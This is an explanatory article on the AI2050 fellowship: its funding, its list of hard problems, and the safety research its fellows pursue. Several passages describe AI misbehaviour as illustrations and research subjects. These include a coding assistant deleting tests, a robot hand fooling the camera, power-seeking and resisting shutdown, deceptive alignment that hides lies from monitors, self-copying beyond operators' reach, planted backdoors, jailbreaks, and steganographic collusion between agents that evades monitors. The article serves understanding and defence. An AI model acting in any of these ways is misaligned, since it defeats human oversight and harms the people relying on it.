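# How Schmidt Sciences' AI2050 programme frames AI safety, alignment and catastrophic risk

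## What is AI2050, and what question does it ask?

AI2050 is a fellowship programme that pays researchers, most of them at universities, to work on problems that its founders believe society must solve to benefit from artificial intelligence (AI). Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and his wife Wendy Schmidt fund it. Between 2022 and 2026 it named 127 fellows, whose subjects include drug discovery, particle physics, the future of work and the safety of AI systems. Two of the ten "hard problems" that guide the awards deal with the safety and alignment of AI, and catastrophic risk appears as an example under one of them.

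The programme began at the couple's philanthropic organisation, Schmidt Futures, which announced it on 16 February 2022 with a commitment of $125 million over five years. Arab News reported that day, in *Ex-Google Eric Schmidt launches $125m fund to back AI research* (2022), citing the Financial Times, that the money would go to individual academics. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived the programme and have chaired it together since. Schmidt had led a United States national commission on AI from 2018 to 2021. Manyika had spent 26 years at the consultancy McKinsey and had advised Schmidt Futures without pay since 2019. Manyika, who compiled the list of hard problems, is also a senior vice president at Google, a leading developer of AI.

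Schmidt Futures traced the idea to two works. One is *The Age of AI: And Our Human Future*, a bestselling book that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, and the computer scientist Dan Huttenlocher. The other is the spring 2022 issue of *Daedalus*, the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which Manyika edited on the subject of AI and society. Its introduction, by Manyika (2022), is titled *Getting AI Right*. That phrase has remained associated with the programme, whose launch announcement referred to problems that are "critical to get right for society to benefit from AI". Both works are about AI's effects on society as a whole, and AI2050 has remained equally broad.

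In 2024 the programme moved to Schmidt Sciences, a non-profit the Schmidts founded that grew out of the science work of Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Sciences also supports astrophysics, the biosciences and climate research. According to its *FAQs*, it is legally a subsidiary of The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation. The programme's purpose did not visibly change. When Schmidt Sciences (2024) introduced its first AI2050 fellows in March 2024, it cited the same co-chairs, the same $125 million and the same list of problems.

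### Fellows and money

AI2050 offers senior fellowships to established leaders in a field and early career fellowships to postdoctoral researchers and academics who do not yet have tenure. Schmidt Sciences' *Fellows Community* page gives the usual numbers as 5 senior and 15 early career fellows a year, though the programme has named more than 15 early career fellows every year since 2023.

Candidates for AI2050 enter through closed nominations and cannot apply themselves. According to a Schmidt Sciences job notice, *Associate, AI2050*, staff then assess the candidates and their proposals, carry out diligence and coordinate an expert review. Each project has to tackle at least one of the hard problems, and the programme's policy is that fellows' work is published and open-source. A funder that invites proposals from the public usually has to specify which research it wants and which it doesn't.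 AI2050 issues no such call, so what it means by safety has to be inferred from its list of problems, its leaders' statements and its choice of fellows.

The early awards were fairly small. Schmidt Futures (2022) set aside up to $4 million for the first 15 early career fellows, with a limit of $300,000 each over two years, and kept that limit for the next 19. Senior fellows get more. Schmidt Futures announced up to $7 million for the seven named in 2023, or up to about $1 million each. Schmidt Sciences (2024) gave a single figure for the 2024 cohort, up to $12 million over two years. Awards now last three years. Schmidt Sciences put the 2025 total at more than $18 million, and the University of Cambridge counted 99 fellows at 42 institutions in eight countries by then. Kohlhaas (2026), in *Three SCS Faculty Members Named 2026 AI2050 Early Career Fellows*, reported up to $16 million for the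 newest cohort.

| Cohort | Senior | Early career | Total | Sum announced | Length of award |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 5 | 15 | 20 | up to $4 million (early career only) | two years (early career) |
| 2023 | 7 | 19 | 26 | up to $12.5 million | two years (early career) |
| 2024 | 5 | 20 | 25 | up to $12 million | two years |
| 2025 | 7 | 21 | 28 | more than $18 million | three years |
| 2026 | 6 | 22 | 28 | up to $16 million | three years |
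| All | 30 | 97 | 127 | about $62.5 million | |

The longer awards have a lower yearly maximum. The average maximum per fellow fell from about $240,000 a year in 2024 to about $190,000 in 2026. This might pay for one or two postdoctoral researchers and some computing, but it would not pay to train a model as large as those the leading companies build. Fellows may receive extra funds for computing and joint projects, and they meet once a year.

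The announced sums come to half of the $125 million pledge, not counting the first five senior fellows, for whom Schmidt Futures gave no figure. Joint projects, computing and running costs presumably account for some of the other half. The published figures don't show how much of the pledge remains unspent.

There is also no public sign of money for new cohorts after the five years end in February 2027. Schmidt Sciences announced the 2026 fellows on 1 October 2026 in "Schmidt Sciences Names 28 AI2050 Fellows Tackling the Defining AI Challenges of Our Time". The announcement is at the top of Schmidt Sciences' *News and Updates* list, which has no item about a second pledge, and Kohlhaas mentions none in his account of the awards. The 2026 fellowships will run until about 2029, so some payments will probably fall after the pledge period, but this doesn't amount to a promise of further grants.

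### Reasoning back from 2050

At the launch, Manyika set out the programme's motivating question. He asked people to imagine that it is 2050 and AI has proved "hugely beneficial to society", and to explain how that came about. Their answer should cover the main problems that people solved and the opportunities they took along the way. His wording was unchanged in October 2026, when *MIT affiliates named 2026 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Fellows* (Moore and Halpern, 2026) quoted it. Manyika has also written an essay on the idea, "Getting AI Right: A 2050 Thought Experiment", which Wladawsky-Berger (2024) discusses.

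Planners call this kind of reasoning backcasting. Unlike forecasting, it starts from a desirable future and works backwards to what must have happened to bring it about. Suppose that by 2050 people live much longer because AI has found new drugs and made diagnosis cheap. For that to happen, the systems must have worked in rural clinics as well as in the teaching hospitals that supplied their training data, and doctors must have had good reason to trust them. Nobody can have used the same knowledge of chemistry to make a weapon harmful enough to cancel out the gains. Somebody must also have paid for access in poor countries. Each of these conditions is something to work on now, and most are safety problems of some kind.

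AI2050 treats safety as a condition of benefit. When the programme named its 2023 senior fellows, Manyika said that AI will bring a net benefit "if we can solve specific hard problems". *Working List of Hard Problems in AI* (Manyika, 2023) follows the same logic, wording each entry as something already achieved. *Ten Hard Problems*, a review of research on the list, likewise makes each headline conditional on success by 2050. However, Manyika uses "solve" loosely. It can mean a dramatic advance, or enough progress to stay "significantly ahead" of a problem while AI and its uses keep changing. A danger that never goes away can therefore still count as solved if researchers keep ahead of it.

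One could instead start by supposing that by 2050 an AI system, or a group of people using one, has killed millions. An analyst would then list the ways this could have happened, judge how likely each is, and look for measures that would have prevented it. Much of the resulting work would be the same, since a world that has benefited from powerful AI has presumably also kept it under control. But the list of work would be shorter, because the world could avoid every AI disaster and still benefit little from the technology if systems stayed unreliable or a few companies and countries kept the gains. Drug discovery and fair access belong in an answer to Manyika's question, but an analyst who aimed only to prevent the disaster would have little reason to include them.

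For catastrophic risk, the more important difference is that assuming a good outcome sets aside how likely a bad one is. Backcasting produces a set of conditions that must all hold, but does not itself give a reason to rank one above another. Someone who starts from disaster has to compare dangers by likelihood and scale, and then even a small chance of an enormous loss can outrank everything else. A backcaster can add such weights, but the motivating question doesn't require them.

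The assumption of success also narrows the range of answers somewhat. An answer could include governments halting the most dangerous work for a decade, provided AI still proved hugely beneficial by 2050, but the question excludes the view that people would be better off if nobody ever built very powerful AI.

There is a practical case for asking the question Manyika's way. He hoped that the list would "crowd talent into the field", and a question about benefit can draw in economists, chemists and philosophers who would not call themselves safety researchers. It also suits donors with mixed views. In 2022, Wendy Schmidt described herself and her husband as "both optimistic and cautious about AI", and Eric Schmidt recalled that nobody had expected the early internet to disrupt elections. In a 2026 statement, printed by the University of Toronto in *Chris Maddison awarded AI2050 fellowship to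 address data scarcity in drug discovery*, he praised researchers who "confront risks before they become crises", then said the aim was for AI to safely become a force for discovery and progress.

### Terms for safety and risk

Robustness is a system's ability to keep working under unfamiliar or hostile conditions. A robot that stacks boxes well in the laboratory but drops them when the lighting changes is not robust. Kohlhaas has the same worry about general-purpose robot models, which learn from huge, hidden datasets and can behave unpredictably in use.

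Alignment means making an AI system pursue what people intend. If a programmer tells a coding assistant to make a program pass its tests, and the assistant deletes the tests, it is misaligned. It may still be robust, if it deletes them consistently under all conditions. The programme's leaders tend to speak of values rather than intentions. Mark Greaves, AI2050's executive director, called keeping AI aligned with human values "the great scientific challenge of our time" when Schmidt Sciences joined an international project on alignment. That is a wider aim, because an assistant that helps someone commit fraud does what its user intends but violates most people's values.

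Interpretability is research into what happens inside an AI system and why it produces its outputs. The University of Cambridge gives an example from physics, where AI models sometimes predict better than the best theories, but scientists cannot see how. Miles Cranmer, the fellow working on this, wants to turn what the models have learned into theories that people can read. A safety researcher might use similar methods to check whether a model that behaves well in a test does so for the right reasons.

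Misuse is harm that people deliberately cause with AI, such as when a fraudster clones a voice to cheat a pensioner out of her savings. The AI may work exactly as its user wishes. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. An agent might copy itself to servers that its operators cannot reach, so that switching off the original would not stop it.

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a society or larger, for example an AI-assisted attack that cuts off a country's electricity for weeks. Misuse, loss of control, or a lack of robustness in software that runs a power grid could each lead to a catastrophe. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic that left no survivors would be the clearest example. The two risks are quite different for a programme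 that reasons back from 2050, because society could still benefit hugely from AI by then if a blackout killed thousands of people in 2031, but not if humans were extinct.

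## How does the list of hard problems describe safety and catastrophic risk?

The phrase "catastrophic risks" appears once on AI2050's list of hard problems, as an example under Hard Problem 3, and "existential risk" does not appear. Manyika gave examples for each of the ten problems and grouped them under four headings.

| Hard Problem | Heading | What people have solved by 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Capabilities | The scientific and technical limits that hold back more powerful AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI) |
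| 2 | Capabilities | Failures of safety, security, robustness and output that cause harm or erode public trust |
| 3 | Capabilities | The safety, control and human alignment of increasingly powerful AI, and eventually of AGI |
| 4 | Impact | How to use AI on one or more of humanity's greatest challenges, such as disease or climate change |
| 5 | Impact | AI's economic effects, including its effects on work |
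| 6 | Impact | Access to AI, and a say in its development, for countries and people now left out |
| 7 | Responsibility | How to research and deploy AI responsibly in different cultures and fields |
| 8 | Responsibility | Misuse, competition and cooperation among countries, companies and others |
| 9 | Co-evolution | How governments, schools and other institutions adapt to AI |
| 10 | Co-evolution | What it means to be human in the age of AI |

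By AGI, Manyika means AI at least as powerful as humans that works on any problem, unlike a program that only plays chess.

### Assurance, alignment and misuse

AI2050's short label for Hard Problem 2 is "assurance". The problem's main sentence covers robustness and security, and its eleven examples include bias, toxic output, misinformation, privacy and psychological harm. Most of these faults already occur in ordinary products, such as a chatbot that invents a drug dose or a hiring tool that marks down women.

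The list does not include the word "interpretability". The closest terms are "intelligibility" and "explainability", which also appear under Hard Problem 2. The terms overlap, but explainability usually means giving people a reason they can follow, such as why a bank's software refused them a loan. Manyika lists explainability next to bias and accuracy, presenting it as a way to earn trust in products. He does not list it as a way to check alignment, which is one use of interpretability in safety research.

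Loss of control belongs under Hard Problem 3, "alignment", though the phrase "loss of control" doesn't appear there either. The examples include AI systems that rewrite themselves, goals that drift, and systems connected to physical equipment. "Provably beneficial systems" echoes the work of Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. As Manyika explains in his *Daedalus* introduction, Russell wants machines to stay uncertain about what people want and to learn it from them. "Normativity and plasticity" refers to the difficulty of deciding which values an AI should follow when people's preferences also change. "Gain of function" comes from virology, where it describes experiments that give a virus new abilities. Next to "self-rewriting systems", it probably means an AI system acquiring abilities that nobody planned.

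The entry gives no size, cause or scenario for "catastrophic risks". It is one of about 70 examples on the list. Manyika does not rank the examples, so this alone doesn't show that he thought it minor. But because it is only one example among many, a researcher can work on Hard Problem 3 without addressing catastrophic risks, for instance by studying how a warehouse robot should hand a box to a worker.

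Misuse belongs mainly to Hard Problem 8, which also covers autonomous weapons, treaties that each side can verify, "stably governing the emergence of AGI", and avoiding development races "at the expense of safety". In such a race, two companies or countries might each skip tests they would otherwise run because they fear coming second. Better alignment methods would not remove that pressure, so the entry addresses a risk that the technical entries do not.

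Counting the word "catastrophic" therefore understates how much of the list is relevant to catastrophe. Misuse (Hard Problem 8), loss of control (Hard Problem 3) and a lack of robustness (Hard Problem 2) could each cause one. But these causes are spread across separate entries, and no entry compares them by likelihood or scale, a gap the list shares with the motivating question.

The list avoids the word "existential", though Manyika knew the term and wrote of "existential control risks" in *Daedalus*. He reported there that some researchers thought such concerns overblown and others thought the risks distant but worth studying now. He did not mention a third group, who thought the danger might be near. In the same season, Struntz (2022) asked him in *A Conversation with James Manyika on "AI & Society"* for one or two things to get right. He put the safety of more powerful AI first and gave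 bias as his example of a harm. He may have left "existential" out of the list to attract researchers who disagree about extinction, but he has not given a reason.

Hard Problems 1 to 3 come under the heading "Capabilities", where the stated goal is "more capable and more general AI" that is also useful, safe and trusted. Safety here is a property of the AI that researchers are building. Any decision not to build that AI would have to come from the governance work under Hard Problem 8.

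Manyika counts staying "significantly ahead" of a problem as solving it, a loose definition that suits some dangers better than others. A company that stays ahead of fraudsters can miss a few scams and still protect most of its customers. If an AI system could cause an irreversible disaster, falling behind once might be enough to allow it. The list doesn't specify how far ahead is far enough or set a stricter standard for the worst harms.

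### What changed in June 2023

Schmidt Futures published the first version of the list on the day of the launch in February 2022 and promised that it "will be updated often". The post *Eric Schmidt's new AI2050 Fund* on LessWrong, a forum whose members discuss AI risk, quotes Hard Problems 2, 3, 5 and 8 from that version. Between February 2022 and June 2023, the main sentences of the three safety entries hardly changed, but the number of examples in them grew from 16 to 27.

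| Hard Problem | Examples added | Examples removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (assurance) | Accuracy; misinformation and other information hazards; reliability; security; privacy and data integrity; social and psychological harms | Goal misspecification |
| 3 (alignment) | Tool use and links to physical systems; multi-agent systems; goal misspecification, drift and corruption; self-improving systems; gain of function; alignment; plasticity | Race conditions |
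| 8 (misuse and competition) | Governance of the most capable systems; misuse by different types of actors | Mechanisms for safety and control |

Hard Problem 3 changed the most. In 2022 its examples were mainly aspirations, such as human-machine cooperation. The 2023 version includes several specific ways a capable system could go wrong. Goal misspecification, which means giving an AI system the wrong objective, was previously grouped with toxic output as an example of a product shortcoming. It is now grouped with control and catastrophic risk, which suits it better if the system is powerful.

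The wording around "catastrophic risks" also changed. In 2022 the term appeared in the same phrase as "race conditions", which suggested a disaster caused by developers in a hurry. The 2023 phrase is "gain of function risks and catastrophic risks", which moves the emphasis to what the system itself might become able to do. Races remain under Hard Problem 8, where they were from the start. The revision also expanded the list beyond extreme risk. It added everyday harms to assurance, and intellectual property and business models to Hard Problem 5, the economic entry.

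In August 2026 the list was still dated June 2023. It was meant to be revised "often", but has had one dated revision in four and a half years.

Wladawsky-Berger summarises a later essay by Manyika on the 2050 question, published in September 2024 in the collection *The Digitalist Papers*. According to the summary, Manyika cut the ten problems to five and listed alignment as a separate problem. His signs of progress included ways to deal with "deception, and manipulation by capable AI systems" and protocols agreed in advance for the arrival of superintelligence. He also named interpretability and the misuse of AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm. None of these is on the 2023 list by name. But Manyika called his selection possibly "idiosyncratic", and AI2050 has not adopted it as its official list.

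### Incompetent systems and competent ones

The fullest commentary on the list is *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (Leech, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2024). Most of its authors worked at Arb Research, a research consultancy. They credit Schmidt and Manyika with the original list and do not say that anyone commissioned the paper. They acknowledge a grant from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, the parent of Schmidt Sciences, and support from the Schelling Residency. The paper is therefore partly Schmidt-funded, though its reading of the programme is fairly independent.

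Their literature review stops in January 2023, apart from a few later additions, and they expected many of their claims about AI's limits to be wrong within a year or two. Their way of dividing up the problems has dated less than their technical findings, which are now out of date.

Leech and colleagues place harm from incompetent systems under Hard Problem 2, and so treat it largely as a problem of robustness. They note that almost every deployed system faces unfamiliar conditions to some degree, because it was trained on past data but is used in the present. Their remedies include more varied training data, adversarial testing, and systems that recognise unfamiliar inputs and fail safely. They also include interpretability under this problem, as a form of monitoring.

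On their reading, Hard Problem 3 concerns competent systems that pursue the wrong goals. The simplest case is specification gaming, in which a system follows its instructions literally but defeats their purpose. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI trained a robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched from one fixed viewpoint and rewarded attempts that looked successful. The hand learned to place itself between the camera and the ball, so it appeared to hold the ball. This was easier to learn than grasping, and the people giving rewards could not see the difference.

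A second camera might have corrected that fault, but Leech and colleagues argue that people cannot list in advance everything they care about, so each fix may leave another loophole. The same thing happens without AI. When British hospitals had to see emergency patients within four hours of arrival, ambulances waited outside so that the clock would not start.

A capable system might also acquire goals that nobody gave it. Suppose a company tells an AI to maximise a factory's output. Gaining money and computing power would help, as would preventing anyone from switching it off. The AI could seek power without valuing it for its own sake, because power is useful for almost any goal. Leech and colleagues cite a theorem suggesting that optimal and near-optimal policies in reinforcement learning, which trains systems by reward, seek power under fairly general conditions. This does not show that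 real trained systems do the same, since they may be far from optimal. Leech and colleagues describe power-seeking as uncommon because most systems at the time could not plan well enough, but that limit no longer holds for the AI agents of 2026.

Leech and colleagues consider deceptive alignment perhaps the greatest risk, though they reported only rudimentary examples in the systems of their day. A deceptively aligned system learns to detect when people are monitoring it and hides behaviour that they would penalise. Ordinary training could encourage this. Suppose people punish an assistant each time they catch it lying. It may learn to stop lying, or to lie only when they can't check, and both would earn the same reward. Harsher punishment makes detectable lies rarer, but it also favours an assistant that waits longer to lie and hides its lies better.

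This account gives Hard Problem 3 a sharper meaning than Manyika's list does, but the division does not fit every entry. Manyika puts "information hazards" under Hard Problem 2, yet correct instructions for making a nerve agent are a hazard because the system is competent. The boundary is not firm in theory either. Leech and colleagues themselves observe that alignment can be seen as a kind of robustness, since an aligned system must keep to the intended goal in situations its training did not cover.

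They also discuss catastrophic risks outside Hard Problem 3. Under Hard Problem 8, they discuss the weakening of nuclear deterrence, unintended escalation and cheaper cyberattacks. They call competition between states a collective action problem, because no single actor can remove the danger by changing its own behaviour. Under Hard Problem 9, on institutions, they repeat the governance researcher Allan Dafoe's list of dangers, which includes lasting totalitarianism, accidental nuclear war and misaligned AI.

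They also see risk as a continuum and dispute the common view that one must choose between working on present harms and working on future ones. In their view, concern about one end does not seem to reduce concern about the other. Work on today's systems is also plausibly the best source of feedback for aligning stronger ones. The robot hand example supports their view, since the same fault could matter far more in a system that runs a laboratory.

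The argument has two weak points. A funder with about 28 fellowships a year has to choose what to support, even if people may be able to worry about everything at once. And feedback from current systems helps least with deceptive alignment, as the paper describes it, because a system that hides its faults gives misleading feedback. The continuum is a good reason to fund both kinds of work, but it doesn't show how to divide the money between them.

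### Faster capabilities, less time

Leech and colleagues are least comfortable with Hard Problem 1. They warn that greater capabilities leave society less time to get used to current AI and prepare for what follows. These preparations include robustness, human oversight, measures against harmful goals, and stable relations between states, which the other entries on the list cover. In the paper's conclusion, Garfinkel calls the work on capabilities and applications "the accelerator pedal".

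Manyika calls for that acceleration in his entry, which sets the goal of more powerful AI, "including artificial general intelligence", and gives higher-level reasoning and agents among its examples. The version that Leech and colleagues used as a heading does not mention AGI. Manyika may have added it in 2023, or they may have left it out, as they abridged other entries too. The June 2023 list presents AGI as something to achieve under Hard Problem 1 and something to control under Hard Problem 3, but does not require that control come first. The LessWrong post raised a similar concern at the launch. Its author welcomed the likely money for safety researchers but could not tell whether a programme that also advanced capabilities would do good on balance.

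AI2050 is unlikely to bring AGI forward noticeably, because its whole $125 million pledge is about 0.13% of the $96 billion that, by the paper's figures, private investors put into AI in 2023. Some work under Hard Problem 1 should also make systems safer, since a model that represents cause and effect may fail less often in unfamiliar conditions.

The stronger objection, from Leech and colleagues, is that industry and academia already spend heavily on capabilities, so another grant there may achieve less than one for neglected work. Manyika similarly wrote in *Daedalus* that too much of the world's effort went to AI's commercial uses and too little to the other conditions for a good outcome. That is an argument for spending AI2050's money mainly on Hard Problems 2 to 10, but the list leaves the choice open. It even includes "multi-agent systems" twice, as an advance to make under Hard Problem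 1 and as a danger to manage under Hard Problem 3.

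## Which safety research has AI2050 funded, and what has changed since 2023?

AI2050 has funded safety research in all five of its cohorts, including work on deceptive models and on rare but disastrous failures. Its share of the programme is harder to establish. Schmidt Sciences' profiles of its fellows usually classify each project under a hard problem or one of the list's headings. The table shows the labels for eleven of the 127 fellows (9%). Most were chosen because they work on safety, so the table can show how Schmidt Sciences classifies such work but not how common it is.

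| Cohort | Alignment | Assurance | Other labels | Fellows shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Dylan Hadfield-Menell | Aditi Raghunathan | Stuart Russell (Capabilities) | 3 of 20 |
| 2023 | Dan Hendrycks, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Jacob Steinhardt | | | 3 of 26 |
| 2024 | Yejin Choi, Roger Grosse | | | 2 of 25 |
| 2025 | | Adam Gleave, Surbhi Goel | | 2 of 28 |
| 2026 | | | Juan Carlos Perdomo (Responsibility) | 1 of 28 |

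Both of the 2025 fellows discussed here are classed under assurance, but two people are too few to represent a cohort of 28. These labels don't show whether safety's share of the awards changed after 2023.

Even a complete count would be hard to interpret, because the labels are loose. Schmidt Sciences labels Stuart Russell's profile "Capabilities", though he wants to build AI that is "provably safe". It labels Adam Gleave's profile "Assurance", though his project is to look for misaligned goals, which belong under Hard Problem 3. Labels also change. An older version of Aditi Raghunathan's profile gave the full "Capabilities" heading, but Schmidt Sciences now uses "Assurance", which suits her work on robustness better.

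The alignment label covers quite different kinds of research. Schmidt Sciences' profile *Dylan Hadfield-Menell* describes work on getting one agent to act consistently with another's goals. Atoosa Kasirzadeh is a philosopher who also writes on governance. Yejin Choi, whose profile quotes Hard Problem 3 in full, develops ways for AI to reflect several human value systems at once. None of this research necessarily concerns catastrophic risk.

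### Looking inside models

Russell's project, from the first cohort, would replace today's dominant technology. He argues that a general-purpose AI should know things and reason with them, as physicists did when they invented a gravitational-wave observatory without large numbers of earlier examples to learn from. He proposes using probabilistic programs, code that represents a system's beliefs and how uncertain they are. A medical program might specify how often a disease causes a fever, then use that to infer the likely disease from a patient's fever. Because the beliefs are explicit, people can inspect them, and Russell hopes to prove mathematically that the system will stay within safe limits.

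In his *Community Perspective* interview with Schmidt Sciences, Russell said he wanted to turn developers away from "gargantuan and completely mysterious systems". The five papers on his profile include one on methods for probabilistic programs and another, from 2024, that reports evidence that a chess-playing neural network had learned to look ahead. Although the chess finding concerns the kind of system he hopes to replace, it matters for safety because a system that plans may be harder to predict from its past behaviour. None of the five papers proves that any general-purpose AI is safe.

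Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, works with existing neural networks. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Dan Hendrycks*, he aims to break a model into smaller parts and adjust them, for instance to make a deceptive AI more truthful. His method, representation engineering, uses the patterns of numbers inside a model as it processes text. If researchers can find the pattern that goes with harmful content, they can watch for it or change it.

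In Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with him, Hendrycks describes one use, a "circuit breaker" that stops the model whenever the harmful pattern appears, whatever the prompt. Developers usually defend a model against jailbreaks, prompts that get round its safeguards, by training it on a large collection of them, but a new jailbreak may still work. A circuit breaker should also stop attacks that nobody has thought of, provided the researchers have found the right pattern. However, someone who splits a dangerous task into innocent-looking questions might never trigger it.

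In the same interview, Hendrycks described a test of whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Doctoral students in virology at Harvard and MIT photographed their benches and petri dishes, then asked a model what to do next. He feared that a capable model would give anyone who could jailbreak it skills that a few hundred specialists now have. When asked about human extinction within 20 years, he replied that people probably would not control all influential AI systems by then. These are his views, not the programme's, but AI2050 published them on its own site, so it does not avoid the subject even though its list of problems does not name it.

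Steinhardt, also named in 2023, uses AI to study other AI. According to Schmidt Sciences' profile *Jacob Steinhardt*, people should be able to verify the resulting explanations without trusting the AI that wrote them. He explained one method in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* interview with him:

1. Researchers collect many examples and look for pairs that a model represents almost identically although their meanings differ, such as a man proposing to a woman and a woman proposing to a man.
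2. A language model reads these pairs and suggests patterns, for example that the first model ignores the order of two objects.
3. The researchers test each suggestion on new cases. If the pattern is real, the model should also confuse the left and right sides of a lane marker, which would matter in a car.

The third step is essential, because the language model's suggestions are often wrong. Steinhardt has also found a gap between what a model represents internally and what it outputs to users. One model answered that it had no information about him, yet its internal representation of Berkeley, his university, was active. Developers had trained it to hold back uncertain claims, so this wasn't sinister deception, but it shows why a safety researcher might not want to rely on a model's answers alone. His profile lists a 2024 paper he wrote with Nika Haghtalab (also a 2023 fellow) and others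 on how difficult it is to safeguard models that customers can train further.

### Rare failures and hidden ones

Schmidt Sciences uses the word "catastrophic" in describing a project from 2024. It writes in the profile *Roger Grosse* that AGI systems "will learn potentially catastrophic capabilities" and that developers will have to demonstrate that the systems are safe. Grosse, who also works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, wants to provide methods for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. One method would identify what a stage of training has changed in a model, so that a developer who had already checked the earlier version could concentrate on the differences.

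The other would find rare behaviours or put an upper limit on their probability. Ordinary testing does this badly. If a model carries out a malign plan in one conversation out of ten million, a developer who runs 100,000 test conversations has a 99% chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then hold 100 million conversations, the model will carry out the plan in about ten of them. Even if every test went well, the developer could only be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 3 in 100,000, which would allow up to about 3,000 failures among the customers' conversations. This also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. Grosse therefore needs methods that use more information than the number of failures.

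Gleave, who runs the research institute FAR.AI, looks for hidden faults in AI models. One team will build models with hidden behaviours, and another will develop tools to find and remove them. *Adam Gleave Named Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Early Career Fellow* (FAR.AI, 2025) points out that computer security teams already work this way. The hidden behaviour might be a backdoor, such as a secret phrase that makes a model leak passwords, or an unwanted goal that the model acquired in training. The searchers can check their tools against a known answer. The method's weakness is that a goal that arises by accident may not resemble one that researchers planted.

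Christian Schroeder de Witt, another 2025 fellow, studies threats that may be impossible to detect. Oxford Sparks' *Two Oxford researchers selected for a 2025 Schmidt Sciences AI2050 Research Fellowship* (2025) credits him with solving a 25-year-old problem in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside something ordinary. If the method is perfect, nobody can tell that there is a message, so two AI agents could in principle coordinate an attack while a monitor read every word they exchanged. He wants to establish the limits of detection and design systems that remain safe even when detection is impossible, for example by restricting how agents communicate.

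Several of the 2026 fellows also work on agents. ELLIS, a European network of AI researchers, reports that Sahar Abdelnabi will study agents that trust one another too much. For instance, a traveller's booking agent might hand over her passport details because a hotel's agent asks for them. Abdelnabi plans several layers of defence, so an attack that gets past one may still fail at the next. Kohlhaas describes a related project by Daniel Fried, who wants agents to verify each other's commitments in ways people can follow.

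Francis Bach, a senior fellow in the same cohort, will build an auditor outside the AI system. It will compare the system's behaviour with explicit safety constraints, then judge whether the evidence supports an action, more information is needed, or the system should defer. For example, an AI that plans laboratory work might have to show that a mixture is stable before heating it. But the auditor can enforce only the constraints that people give it, and Leech and colleagues doubted that anyone could list in advance everything that matters.

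These projects suggest that the subject of the research has changed since 2023. Hendrycks and Steinhardt study what happens inside a model, while Schroeder de Witt, Abdelnabi and Fried study interactions between agents. The 2023 list already included multi-agent systems among the dangers under Hard Problem 3, so AI2050 did not have to revise it to support the multi-agent projects.

### Drugs, history and public services

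Much of the programme has little to do with such dangers. Kelly Chibale, a 2023 senior fellow at the University of Cape Town, works on drug discovery in Africa. According to the University of Toronto, Chris Maddison, named in 2026, wants to help AI find drugs when data are scarce. In their work, safety mainly means that a drug must not harm the patient.

Fellows interested in AI safety may propose projects on other subjects. Philip Torr of Oxford lists AI safety among his research fields, but he is using his 2025 senior fellowship for what he called his "dream project", a "digital co-historian" that would use AI to help scholars search archives and compare explanations of the past. Schmidt Sciences' profile of Juan Carlos Perdomo describes a 2026 project on how public institutions should use AI to decide who gets scarce help, such as extra tutoring or a medical screening. An unfair system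 of this kind could harm many people, but it would not risk a catastrophe.

### How the announcements changed

The 2022 launch announcement had a fairly defensive headline, in which Schmidt Futures was starting AI2050 "to Protect Our Human Future in the Age of Artificial Intelligence", which echoes the title of Schmidt's book. When the first early career fellows were named later, Schmidt asked people to attend to AI's "potential benefits and risks", as quoted in Northeastern University's *Dr. Sina Fazelpour Selected as an AI2050 Early Career Fellow*. For the 2023 senior fellows, Schmidt Futures emphasised work that would "accelerate progress in AI".

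In December 2024 Schmidt said that the benefits "can far outweigh the challenges" if people act thoughtfully. Schmidt Sciences then described projects on particle physics, maternal deaths and household chores, "all with an emphasis on safety and effectiveness". Readers can learn little about any one project from such a broad use of "safety". A model of particle collisions and a robot that handles kitchen knives need very different kinds of safety, and neither kind has to involve the malign plans that concern Grosse.

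Schmidt was more enthusiastic in November 2025, when Oxford Sparks quoted him as saying that "AI is underhyped, especially when it comes to its potential to benefit humanity." Gleave and Schroeder de Witt received their fellowships that day, so AI2050 was still funding safety research. The University of Cambridge's *Cambridge researcher awarded Schmidt Sciences fellowship to ensure AI benefits society* mentions "safer and more trustworthy AI models" between AI scientists and medical research in its account of the same cohort. By October 2026 Schmidt was praising researchers who confront risks early.

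His emphasis therefore moved back and forth. None of these remarks mentions catastrophe, although some of the fellows' projects address it. An announcement is weaker evidence of what the programme supports than the projects themselves, because it has to describe more than 20 people in a few lines and be acceptable to their universities as well as the donors.

### A separate programme for safety

Schmidt Sciences also set up a grant programme for AI safety. Its draft research agenda, *SAFE-AI*, appeared in September 2024 and dealt mainly with how to test AI systems. Developers compare models on standard sets of tasks, called benchmarks, but the scientific basis of these benchmarks is often unclear. A model may do well because the test questions were in its training data. A result for a small model may not hold for a larger one, and a proof that one agent is safe may not apply to a group of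 agents. Schmidt Sciences wanted methods whose results would still hold after such changes and would give users a measurable degree of confidence.

The agenda favours some kinds of mathematical guarantee. Researchers can already prove that certain small changes to an image will not change how a program classifies it, but no comparable proof exists for a complicated property such as honesty. Schmidt Sciences also planned to fund tests for faults that were holding back AI in education and healthcare, including inaccuracy, hate speech, deception and misunderstanding what a user wants. Most of this work falls under assurance, although deception and misunderstood intentions are close to alignment problems.

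The exclusions are more surprising. Schmidt Sciences did not plan to fund research into catastrophic risk, in which it included chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, cybersecurity capabilities, and systems that copy themselves or acquire resources. It also ruled out:

- policy, ethics and governance research, which it called hugely important but left to other grants
- red-teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave, which it considered engineering and not basic science
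- conventional formal verification, because it doubted that this would work on the largest language models and a British agency already planned to fund it
- new methods specifically for making AI safer, though it expected some to emerge from the research it funded

It gave no reason for excluding catastrophic risk, and it said it would revisit all of the exclusions.

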